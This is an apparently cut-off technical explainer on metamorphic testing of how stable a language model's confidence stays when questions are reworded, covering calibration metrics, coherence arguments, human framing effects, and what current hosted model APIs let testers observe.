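# Metamorphic testing of model confidence under small input changes

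## Metamorphic testing and model confidence

Metamorphic testing checks software by comparing its outputs on two or more related inputs, so the tester does not need to know the right output for any of them. The method dates from 1998, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model can also give a confidence with its answer, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. If someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, that number should arguably stay about the same. A tester can check whether it does by asking the question both ways and comparing the two numbers.

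### The oracle problem

An oracle is anything testers can use to check whether an output is correct, such as a table of known answers, a second program or a knowledgeable person. Often they have none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the path exists, but on a large network it is impractical to check that it is the shortest. The tester can instead run the program again with the start and destination exchanged. If every link works in both directions, the two distances must be equal, so a difference means the program has a fault.

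Suppose a program that computes sines returns 0.8415 for 57.3°, and the tester has no table to check it against. Since sin(180° − x) = sin x for every angle, the program should return the same value for 122.7°. If it returns 0.8402 instead, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

The sine identity is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a system's outputs on related inputs should compare. The starting input is the original, and the input made from it is the variant (software testers call them source and follow-up test cases). Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x′ = π − x and Rₒ is equality, up to rounding error. A violation points to a fault,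 provided that every correct program would satisfy the rule. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a broken program that returns 0 for every angle also passes the sine test each time.

Chen and colleagues started from the observation that testers set aside the test cases a program had passed, although each one could help them design the next. About ten years later the idea reached machine learning, where programs learn properties of data for which nobody has the correct answers in advance. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), a Columbia University report, classified changes to the input data that should leave a learning program's output unchanged or alter it predictably. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.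 *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested neural networks that steer cars, adding rain, fog and blur to road images, and found thousands of erroneous behaviours. Testers later applied the method to language software, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 studies that combined it with large language models. The combination is attractive because an open question may have many acceptable answers and people who can grade them are expensive.

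### Relations that demand no change, and relations that demand one

An invariance relation says that the output should not change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested programs that label the sentiment of tweets to airlines as positive, negative or neutral. They swapped two neighbouring letters, so that "no thanks" became "no thakns", and expected the label to stay the same. A directional relation says that the output should change in a stated way. They added "You are lame." to the end of a tweet and expected the sentiment not to become more positive, counting a failure only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment service, as of late 2019, failed 10.2% of the typo tests and 34.6% of the tests with an added negative phrase.

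Testers need both sorts of relation because a program that ignores its input satisfies every invariance relation. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, found something close to this when they tested DistilBERT, a small pretrained classifier, on about 200 short reviews. The model's label stayed the same after every synonym replacement and 98.5% of typos, but it switched only 28.5% of the time when they inserted a negation, as in "The movie was not good". They inserted the negations by template, so faulty edits may explain some of the misses, but the low switch rate still makes the perfect score on synonyms less impressive.

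In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, Jung and Chang (2026) edited each mathematical word problem once in a way that must not change the correct answer and, where their rules allowed, once in a way that should change it, for instance by reversing a comparison. The second edit was meant to catch models that reproduce a memorized solution even when the problem has changed. In their data it added little, and most of the information about which answers were wrong came from the first edit.

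### Kinds of confidence

The word confidence covers several quantities, and they need different kinds of access to the model.

| Kind | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier probability | The probability a classifier assigns to the label it chose | The classifier's output scores |
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to a piece of text it produced | Probabilities returned along with the text |
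| Verbalized confidence | The figure the model writes when someone asks how sure it is | Final text only |
| Agreement confidence | The share of repeated or reworded queries that give the same answer | Final text only, from several queries |

The last two work with black-box access, which means only sending inputs and reading final outputs. Hosted services differ in how much more they return.

A classifier divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of labels and normally reports the probability of the top label as its confidence. A shift in confidence is meaningful only when both figures refer to the same label. If the label switches from positive at 0.99 to negative at 0.99, the reported confidence is unchanged even though the classifier has reversed its verdict. The small average shifts in Karanam and Bhargav's test, 0.0011 for synonyms and 0.0145 for negation, therefore do not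 by themselves show that the classifier was stable.

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, rather than choosing from a fixed list. It assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. Software usually reports these probabilities as natural logarithms (logprobs), so −0.105 stands for a probability of 0.90. The tester has to combine them to get one figure for a whole answer. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying gives 0.72. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives about 0.85, and this method stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Both figures describe a particular wording, and a model may put nearly all its probability on one fact but split that probability among several phrasings. One remedy, known as P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether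 it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

Verbalized confidence is the easiest kind to collect, because researchers only have to prompt the model for a number along with its answer. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it may not match the token probabilities or how often the model is right.

To measure agreement confidence, the tester asks a question several times and records how often the answers match, so eight matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.8. This requires more queries and a rule for when two answers are the same (Jung and Chang's software treats 0.5 and 1/2 as one answer). A model that makes the same mistake all ten times still scores 1.0. Testing the stability of the score requires separate batches of queries for the original question and the variant, because pooling the rewordings into one score leaves no second score to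 compare it with. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) left agreement methods out of their stability experiments because their measures already rely on comparing several responses.

Xia and colleagues list two more families of methods. One trains a second model to predict when the first is right. The other uses the first model's internal states, often by training a small classifier on them. Someone with only black-box access and no correct answers can't read internal states or train a predictor on answers marked right or wrong.

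### Calibration and the scores that need correct answers

Researchers have mostly judged confidence by its calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The literature mostly uses three scores, all of which can be computed from a hypothetical set of twenty answers. The model gave ten of them a confidence of 0.9 and got seven right, and gave the other ten a confidence of 0.6 and got six right.

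Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (bin's share of all answers) × |share correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In the example, the gap is 0.2 in one bin and 0 in the other, so ECE = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10, where 0 is a perfect score.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

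Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. The penalties for the twenty answers add up to 4.90, so the score, which is their average, is 0.245. Lower is better, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so these confidences are barely useful.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

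AUROC = P(c_correct > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_correct = c_wrong)

Thirteen correct and seven wrong answers make 91 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher figure in 28 pairs and ties in 45, so, counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (28 + 22.5)/91, or about 0.55. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, Jung and Chang measured an AUROC of 0.734 for the average token log-probability, over 4,497 answers from five small models to mathematical problems. Answer length, with shorter answers treated as more confident, gave 0.575.

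Confidence figures can do well on these scores while carrying very little information. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers to each. A method that assigned 0.5 to every answer had an ECE of 0.00, because half of all the answers were correct, though its AUROC was only 0.50. Another method gave all ten answers to a question the same figure, the true chance of answering that question correctly. It scored 0.01 on ECE, 0.17 on Brier and 0.83 on AUROC, but it would not have helped a user choose between two answers to the same question.

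None of the three scores can be computed until somebody has marked each answer right or wrong, which brings the oracle problem back.

### The stability relation

A stability check needs no marking. Write c(x) for the confidence that comes with the model's answer to an original x, and let x′ be a variant with the same meaning. The relation under test is

|c(x) − c(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε, the tolerance, is the largest shift that the tester accepts as no change. In practice it has to be above zero. Zheng and colleagues point out that identical prompts can produce different outputs even on settings that should remove all randomness, because of details of the software and hardware. DeepTest faced a similar need for slack with steering, and its relation asked only that a car behave similarly under different lighting.

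The input x consists of an instruction and the question or text it applies to, and experimenters disagree about which to vary. Cho and colleagues change the text and hold the instruction fixed. Xia and colleagues keep the question fixed and reword the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compare confidence only where the answers mean the same. They define robustness as the inequality above with both the question and the answer held constant.

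For example, a model might answer "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" with 1869 at a confidence of 0.95, but give the same answer to the variant "What year was it when the Suez Canal opened?" at a confidence of 0.70. With ε set at 0.10, this shift of 0.25 violates the relation. The tester can record the violation without knowing whether 1869 is correct.

An answer flip, in which the answer itself changes, is a different failure. Cho and colleagues show a real example, in which they gave GPT-4 a short description and a claim and asked whether the claim followed from the description, contradicted it, or was neutral. GPT-4 answered neutral, but after a paraphrase it answered that the claim followed. A tester could not judge stability by comparing the two confidences here, since they belong to different answers.

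Some violations come from faulty tests rather than faulty models. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models, saw failures in 18% on average, and then inspected 937 violations by hand. Only around 60% were genuine. Confidence is likely to be harder to test than labels, because an edit that should leave the label unchanged may still justify a different probability. Zheng and colleagues illustrate an invariance relation with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". Both should indeed be labelled positive, but "excellent" is stronger evidence of a positive opinion, so a good classifier's confidence might well rise from 0.90 to 0.99.

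Passing the check is only weak evidence that the stated confidence is accurate. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Xia and colleagues found that verbalized confidence hardly changed when they reworded the instruction. Its standard deviation across wordings that drew equivalent answers, averaged over eleven models, was about 0.02. However, its expected calibration error on the same questions was 0.61.

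## When confidence should stay the same

Under the stability relation, a model's confidence should stay the same when the original and the variant have the same meaning and the model gives the same answer to both, because that answer is either right in both cases or wrong in both. If a model gives "1869" a probability of 0.95 under one wording of the Suez Canal question and 0.70 under the other, it has assigned two probabilities to the same fact, and they cannot both be its best estimate.

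The argument assumes that the model has the same information each time. Some small edits change that information, and then a shift in confidence can be the right response.

### The argument from coherence

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the argument using probability theory. They group questions with the same meaning into a class [x] and answers with the same meaning into a class [y], then define an ideal confidence c([x], [y]) as the probability that [y] is the correct answer to [x]. This function depends only on meaning, so a paraphrase cannot change its value. If a model's reported confidence changes with the wording, it cannot accurately represent any such function.

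They justify treating confidence this way with two older results. A 1946 theorem by Richard Cox implies that any consistent system of beliefs about such events behaves like a set of probabilities. Frank Ramsey's Dutch book argument of 1926 treats a probability as a fair price for a bet. For example, a model might be willing to buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if 1869 is correct, at a price equal to its stated confidence. If that confidence is 70% under one wording and 95% under the other, a trader can buy the contract from the model for 70 cents and sell it an identical one for 95 cents. The trader keeps the 25-cent difference whether or not 1869 is correct, because any dollar received on the first contract is owed on the second.

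Matta and colleagues argue that the two figures should match even if they come from separate conversations and the model has no memory of the first, because both estimate the same quantity. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain in one conversation should not give a 40% chance of rain and cold in another, even after forgetting the first.

The test checks whether any single set of probabilities could have produced the reported figures, which doesn't require assuming that a language model has beliefs. If none could, either the model's underlying estimates conflict or the method of extracting them distorts them. A failed paraphrase check alone cannot show which.

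### Framing effects in people

People break the same requirement. *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) showed that people reverse their preferences when the same problem is described differently. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman called the requirement invariance, meaning that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They considered it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it.

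In one of their examples, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and all 100 live through radiation. Others read that 10 of 100 die during or just after surgery and none die during radiation. Both groups also saw figures for one and five years, again as survivors or as deaths. Of the 217 people who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

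These respondents chose a treatment and did not state a probability, so the parallel with model confidence is loose. *Decision under Conflict*, a 1989 technical report, made the parallel closer by applying invariance to judgments as well as choices, and to how a response is elicited as well as how the options are described. For a language model, the elicitation method would include the instruction to give a confidence figure.

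Work on support theory dealt with probabilities directly. *Support Theory* (1994) proposed that different descriptions of one event can lead people to different probabilities for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give "homicide" as an example. "Homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" covers exactly the same deaths, but people tend to judge the longer description more probable. In the theory, each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it, and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

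P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a fuller description of the same event raises s(A) from 3 to 4 while s(B) stays at 7, the judged probability of A rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

Despite such failures, Tversky and Kahneman considered invariance essential to a theory of how people should choose, though false as a description of how they do choose. They also described how people could achieve it, by converting every version of a problem into the same standard form before evaluating it. Listeners already do this with grammar, since they quickly forget whether a sentence was active or passive. Similarly, a question-answering system would satisfy the stability relation, apart from any randomness in the answering itself, if it reduced all paraphrases of a question to identical text before answering.

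### What a violation costs

The betting argument shows that two figures conflict. Squared error, the penalty behind the Brier score, shows how much the conflict costs. Let p be the probability, shared by both inputs, that the answer is correct, and let m be the average of the two figures, (c + c′)/2. Expanding the squares gives

(c − p)² + (c′ − p)² = 2(m − p)² + (c − c′)²/2

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so

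(c − p)² + (c′ − p)² ≥ (c − c′)²/2

If a model gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 when both should equal p, the two squared errors add up to at least 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The total is that low only if p is 0.75, halfway between the two confidences. If p is 0.9, the first confidence has no error, but the total rises to 0.09.

The identity also holds when the actual outcome y, 1 or 0, replaces p. Replacing both figures with their average therefore cuts the total Brier penalty by exactly (c − c′)²/2 whether or not the answer is correct, so a tester can compute the reduction without an answer key. For 0.9 and 0.6, the total falls from 0.17 to 0.125 if the answer is right and from 1.17 to 1.125 if it is wrong. The average may not beat the better of the two figures, but the tester cannot know which one that is without the key. When the answer is right, the penalty is 0.01 for 0.9 alone and 0.0625 for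 the average of 0.75.

The bound depends on the square of the shift, so modest violations can add little loss. A shift of 0.10 guarantees a loss of only 0.005 across the two answers. Repairing inconsistencies of that size may therefore do little for accuracy.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tried such a repair on forecasts of future events. They wrote ten consistency rules, one of which requires equal probabilities for equivalent questions. They then built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them consistent. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules they had optimized for, but not on the others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. Across different forecasters, however, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded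 0.9 for some rules but was weak for others.

Paleka and colleagues also put a price on each violation. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a simulated betting market and compute the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. Applied to two wordings of one question, with both forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, their definition gives

V = −2 ln(√(cc′) + √((1 − c)(1 − c′)))

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" scores a pair of confidence values by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against both. Values of 0.50 and 0.60 score about 0.01, which the paper uses as the threshold for a failed check. Like the tolerance ε, this threshold allows for variation between runs. Values of 0.89 and 0.99 also differ by 0.10, but they score 0.057, nearly six times as high. That seems right, since the second shift cuts the implied chance of error from 11% to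 1%. A fixed tolerance ε treats the two shifts as equal.

### Calibration does not imply stability

A model can be perfectly calibrated under each of two wordings even if its confidence changes between them. This can happen, for example, when it answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, and gives the same answers under both wordings.

| | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the wrong answer | Calibration error | Brier score |
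|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second wording | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first wording, half of the answers given a confidence of 0.5 are correct. Under the second, every answer given 1 is correct and every answer given 0 is wrong. The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated under both wordings, yet it changes by 0.5 on each answer.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the same numbers for weather forecasts. It rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another forecasts 50% every day. To explain the difference they split the Brier score into two parts:

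Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of rainy days among the days that received it. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. The constant forecaster scores 0 on calibration and 0.25 on refinement, because its single group contains equal numbers of rainy and dry days. The first wording in the two-question example has the same defect. Under the second wording, the model's confidence figures separated the right answer from the wrong one, so the model had information that it left unused under the first. Setting the figures to 0.5 under both wordings would satisfy the stability relation but lose that information.

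Real differences between prompts are smaller, but they can also favour one wording over another. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and asked two models, from the DeepSeek and Sonnet families, to rate them again under equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt moved 4.0% to 9.1% of answers across a confidence of 0.8, which matters if software sends answers below 0.8 to a person. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 or less. These differences are rough because there were only nine and eight audited errors to rank, but they give no reason to expect one wording to be best for every model.

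If enough answers have been marked right or wrong, a disagreement between two wordings can show which confidence figures are wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves a result of this kind for any two models that predict probabilities, and the method can also be applied to two wordings put to one model, as long as the answers match. Suppose that on the questions where the first wording gives clearly higher confidence, its average is 0.85 and the second wording's is 0.65. The actual share of correct answers in that group cannot equal both. If it is 0.75, each wording is off by 0.10, and at any other value one of them is off by more. The method corrects a model that the data contradict so that its average confidence matches the share of correct answers in the group, then repeats this for another group on which the two models disagree. Each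 correction lowers the squared error, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds with two models that nearly agree.

They promise agreement, but not truth. If it rains on half of all days, outcomes alone cannot show whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether chance had settled each day's weather in advance. In their account, the probability for a single question is therefore unknowable, although data can still refute a model that assigns one. This is a caveat to the squared-error bound stated with a shared p, but not to the version that uses the actual outcome instead.

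### Stability does not imply calibration

A model that reports 0.95 confidence in every answer passes every invariance check, even with ε set to zero. If 60% of its answers are correct, its expected calibration error is 0.35. Lowering its constant confidence to 0.60 would reduce that error to zero. The model would then pass both invariance and calibration tests, but its confidence scores wouldn't help users decide which answers to trust.

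If a forecaster gives the same confidence every time, no later correction can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Foster and Hart describe a forecaster with the opposite weakness, who gives a 75% chance of rain on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day. This forecaster's calibration score is 1/16, which is worse than the constant forecaster's, but anyone who noticed the pattern could read 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%.

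Matta and colleagues found something close to the constant case when they tested a Qwen reasoning model. Its verbalized confidence and P(True) scores clustered so near the extremes that paraphrasing a question moved them by only about 0.025 on average. On a separate set of factual questions, both measures were badly calibrated and barely ranked right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.596. Agreement confidence, based on sixteen samples per question, reached an AUROC of 0.825 but moved by 0.163 between paraphrases. Part of that movement is sampling noise, since sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. Ranking the three methods by stability alone would have put last the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In a smaller run on nine other models, the average spread of verbalized confidence between paraphrases ranged from 0.12 to 0.64, so not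 every model's scores cluster this way.

### Edits that justify a shift

Some edits make a question ambiguous. "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" has one answer, Tbilisi. If the variant omits "the country of", the asker might mean the American state, whose capital is Atlanta. A model that still answers Tbilisi should be less confident, and a tester who recorded that lower confidence as a failure would be blaming the model for a bad variant. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording only the instructions. They add that larger edits are hard to make without changing the meaning of some questions, so variants need to be validated before their confidence scores are compared.

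Other edits add evidence. "In what year did the Suez Canal open, after ten years of digging?" has the same correct answer as the plain question. But a model that connects the canal with 1859, when digging began, can use the extra phrase to work out 1869, so its confidence should rise.

Fuller descriptions of the kind studied in support theory are harder to classify. Replacing "homicide" with "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, who would already have considered both possibilities. Koehler and colleagues suggest that for people, such a description may bring overlooked possibilities to mind or make them more prominent. If a language model responds in the same way, the shift in confidence is a real violation, because the probability of the event has not changed. But the model's confidence may be more accurate for the fuller description,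 so the tester should not assume that the original figure was right.

### When the edit makes the model less accurate

A typo can leave a question's meaning intact and still make the model worse at answering it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 85 right when they are spelled correctly but only 70 when they contain typos. It gives the same answer to both versions of 75 questions, and 68 of those shared answers are correct. Suppose also that the model cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but its confidence matches its accuracy on each kind of text. It therefore reports 0.85 for every clean question and 0.70 for every misspelled one.

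This model is perfectly calibrated on both sets. With a tolerance of 0.10, it still violates the stability relation on all 75 pairs with matching answers, even though the two answers in each pair are either both right or both wrong. The conflict arises because the tester can compare the two replies, but the model answers each question separately. A match is evidence that the answer is correct. The shared answers are correct in 68 of the 75 pairs, or 91%, which is higher than either figure, but the model doesn't have that evidence when it answers.

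Where marked answers exist, the tester can resolve the conflict by comparing the shift in confidence with the shift in accuracy:

excess shift = (mean c′ − mean c) − (accuracy on variants − accuracy on originals)

Here confidence and accuracy both fell by 0.15, so the excess is zero and the drop in confidence was justified. If the model had still reported 0.85 on the misspelled questions, it would have passed the stability check but been overconfident by 0.15. The comparison has to include every pair, because accuracy cannot differ within pairs whose answers match. Without answers marked right or wrong, the tester cannot tell whether a drop in confidence after a typo is a fault or a sound response to harder text.

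### When the answer changes

Because the confidences before and after an answer flip belong to different answers, the stability relation applies only to pairs whose answers mean the same:

if y and y′ are equivalent, then |c(x) − c(x′)| ≤ ε

Comparing confidence only when the answer stays the same can exclude a lot of data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and five paraphrases. Only a minority of the models consistently chose the same option across all six versions. The questions that remain are probably easier for the model, so a small average shift in confidence on them is weak evidence about the rest.

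Leaving out wordings that change the model's answer can also completely hide failures. The score that Xia and colleagues use includes a wording only if its answer matches the one given under the default instruction, and it depends on the standard deviation of the remaining confidences. If every other wording changes the answer, only the default confidence remains, so the standard deviation is zero and the question counts as perfectly stable. Testers should therefore report how often the answer changes alongside any stability score.

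Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, hold that confidence should be robust when the meaning of the question or instruction is preserved, and they search for edits that lower it. They record drops in confidence separately from changes of answer, and they count answer changes separately for answers that were originally right and originally wrong. The second distinction is useful because abandoning a right answer always lowers accuracy, while abandoning a wrong one may raise it. However, some of their edits delete or reorder words, so not every drop in confidence comes from a variant with the same meaning.

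Coherence still limits the figures after a flip. If the two answers exclude each other, at most one can be correct, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

if y and y′ cannot both be correct, then c(x) + c(x′) ≤ 1

Confidences in answers that cannot both be correct should add up to at most 1, so a model that gives 1869 at 0.95 and then 1859 at 0.90 exceeds the limit by 0.85. The rule does not apply to answers such as "Egypt" and "Africa", which can both be correct. People often break it too. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that a student majored in one of four subjects and asked how likely each subject was. Only seven people gave probabilities that totaled 1 or less. Matta and colleagues added up the Qwen model's verbalized confidence over the different answers it gave to the same question. The total should have been 1, and on average it was off by about 5.

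A tester can also rule out answer flips by supplying a fixed answer and rewording only the request for a confidence figure. The tester can then use every pair, and any shift in confidence beyond ordinary variation between runs comes from the rewording. This setup is less realistic, because users normally receive an answer and its confidence together, and it misses rewordings that would have changed the answer.

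## What can be observed through a hosted service

Most people use the strongest language models through a hosted service, sending text to a company's servers and getting text back. The company decides what else comes with the reply. Someone testing confidence would want token probabilities, control over the randomness of sampling, the text of the model's reasoning, and a model version that doesn't change during the test. As of early December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer little of this.

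### What the main services return

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the options for token probabilities (logprobs) and temperature from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort governs how much a model works through a problem before it replies, and temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so they offer neither option. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, also rejects "none", so under the same rule it would offer neither.

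GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna do accept "none" as a reasoning setting. But a tester who switches reasoning off to get token probabilities is testing a different configuration from the one most users rely on for hard questions, and its answers and confidence may differ.

An option that a service permits may still fail. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each token they produced. Requests to three of them failed with a server error when the developer also asked for two or more candidate tokens at each position. Another developer later got twenty candidates from GPT-5.4. The candidates matter for P(True), which depends on the probability of the token "True". If the model produces "False" with a probability of 0.7 and the service returns no other candidates, the tester knows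 only that "True" had a probability of at most 0.3.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also restricts sampling. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, it tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the choice to the more probable tokens. Requests to the older Claude Opus 5 return an error if any of the three differs from its default. Developers cannot switch off reasoning on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and the model determines when and how much to reason. Anthropic's migration guides describe no option for returning token probabilities.

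Fable 5.2 also does not accept prefilled replies, in which the developer writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. With prefilling, a tester could hold the answer fixed by supplying "The answer is 1869. My confidence is" and letting the model add the number. On Fable 5.2 the tester has to put the answer in the question instead, as in "Someone answered 1869. How likely is that to be correct?" This may result in a different confidence figure, because the model is judging an answer it did not just produce.

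Google used to return token probabilities for its Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the newer models did not. A reply on the forum confirmed that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer described a request that had worked until that day, when it began to return an error. The older models are not an easy alternative, because in September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users.

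Google declared temperature, top_p and top_k obsolete in July 2026. According to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model ignores them. This is worse for a tester than an error message, because someone who sets the temperature to zero to make replies as repeatable as possible will see the request succeed and may wrongly attribute every remaining difference to the rewording.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists three thinking levels, with medium as the default. The forum reply about logprobs covered only the 3.X models, so a tester would need to check with a trial request whether Gemini 4 Argon returns logprobs before planning a test that relies on them.

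### Hidden reasoning and changing models

OpenAI does not return the text of its models' reasoning, although it bills for it and reports how many tokens it took. Opus 5 omits the text by default and supplies a summary on request. Neither a summary nor a token count is a probability, but the count may still be worth recording because OpenAI's models adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the task. If a rewording triples the reasoning without changing the answer or the stated confidence, the variant may have been harder for the model.

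Hidden reasoning can also cause missing data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic count reasoning towards the limit on a reply's length, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible text. A tester who expects a year and a number might set the limit at 50 tokens and get many empty replies. OpenAI suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. Dropping the empty replies would bias the results, because the model is likely to be least certain on the questions that need the most reasoning.

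A test also needs to use the same model throughout, which a model's name does not guarantee. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester who ran the original inputs on October 7 and the variants on October 9, under the same name, would have compared two different models. Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" are meant to switch to newer models, but "gemini-3.7-flash" appears to refer to one fixed model.

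Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed identifier, although it has no date. The model list in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* includes dated versions of several older models, such as GPT-5.5 of April 23, 2026, but gives only undated names for GPT-6 models. Dated versions can also be withdrawn. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after which nobody can repeat a test of it.

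Two optional features can change what a tester measures even when the requested model name stays the same. Anthropic lets developers resend refused requests automatically to another model, which for Fable 5.2 can be Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If the service refuses a variant but accepts the original, the two confidence figures could come from different models, so a tester should leave this feature off. The tester should also set the reasoning effort explicitly. Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so comparing them on default settings would combine the effects of model and effort.

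### What each level of access allows

Open-weight models avoid most of these limits. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define the model, so a tester can download them and run the model on rented or private computers. The tester can then read the probability of every possible next token, choose the temperature, see all of the reasoning, and keep the same copy for years. This access let Matta and colleagues compare token-based and verbalized confidence on a Qwen model. Their results do not apply to a hosted model that outsiders cannot inspect.

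In the table, each level of access includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level of access | Confidence figures available | Checks still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Final text only | Verbalized confidence, agreement confidence, an outside model's estimate | Stability of each figure, answer flips, directional relations, and whether confidences in conflicting answers total more than 1 |
| Probabilities of the tokens produced | Token probability of the answer given | Stability of token probability, when both answers use the same words |
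| Probabilities of rival tokens, and a choice of temperature | P(True), and the split among listed options | Shifts in the probability of an option the model did not choose, and agreement at a chosen temperature |
| The weights, run by the tester | Probability of any answer the tester supplies, and estimates from internal states | Comparison of one fixed answer across all wordings, and exact reruns on the same model later |

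The last column leaves out calibration because measuring it requires answers marked right or wrong, which a tester may have or lack at any level of access.

Token probabilities are also less informative for models that reason first. Suppose an open-weight model reasons its way to 1869 in seven runs out of ten and to 1859 in the other three. By the time it writes the answer, the reasoning has already settled the matter, so each answer might get a token probability of 0.99. The model's chance of answering 1869 is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced:

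P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, if all the remaining probability in the other three runs goes to 1869. The token probability from a single run would be 0.99 whichever year the model gave. Repeated runs show the disagreement and need only the final text, so the lack of logprobs matters less when testing a hosted reasoning model than the table might suggest.

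### Asking the model for a number

Verbalized confidence takes one call per question and works with every service that returns text. The tester adds an instruction such as "Give your answer, then the probability from 0 to 1 that it is correct."

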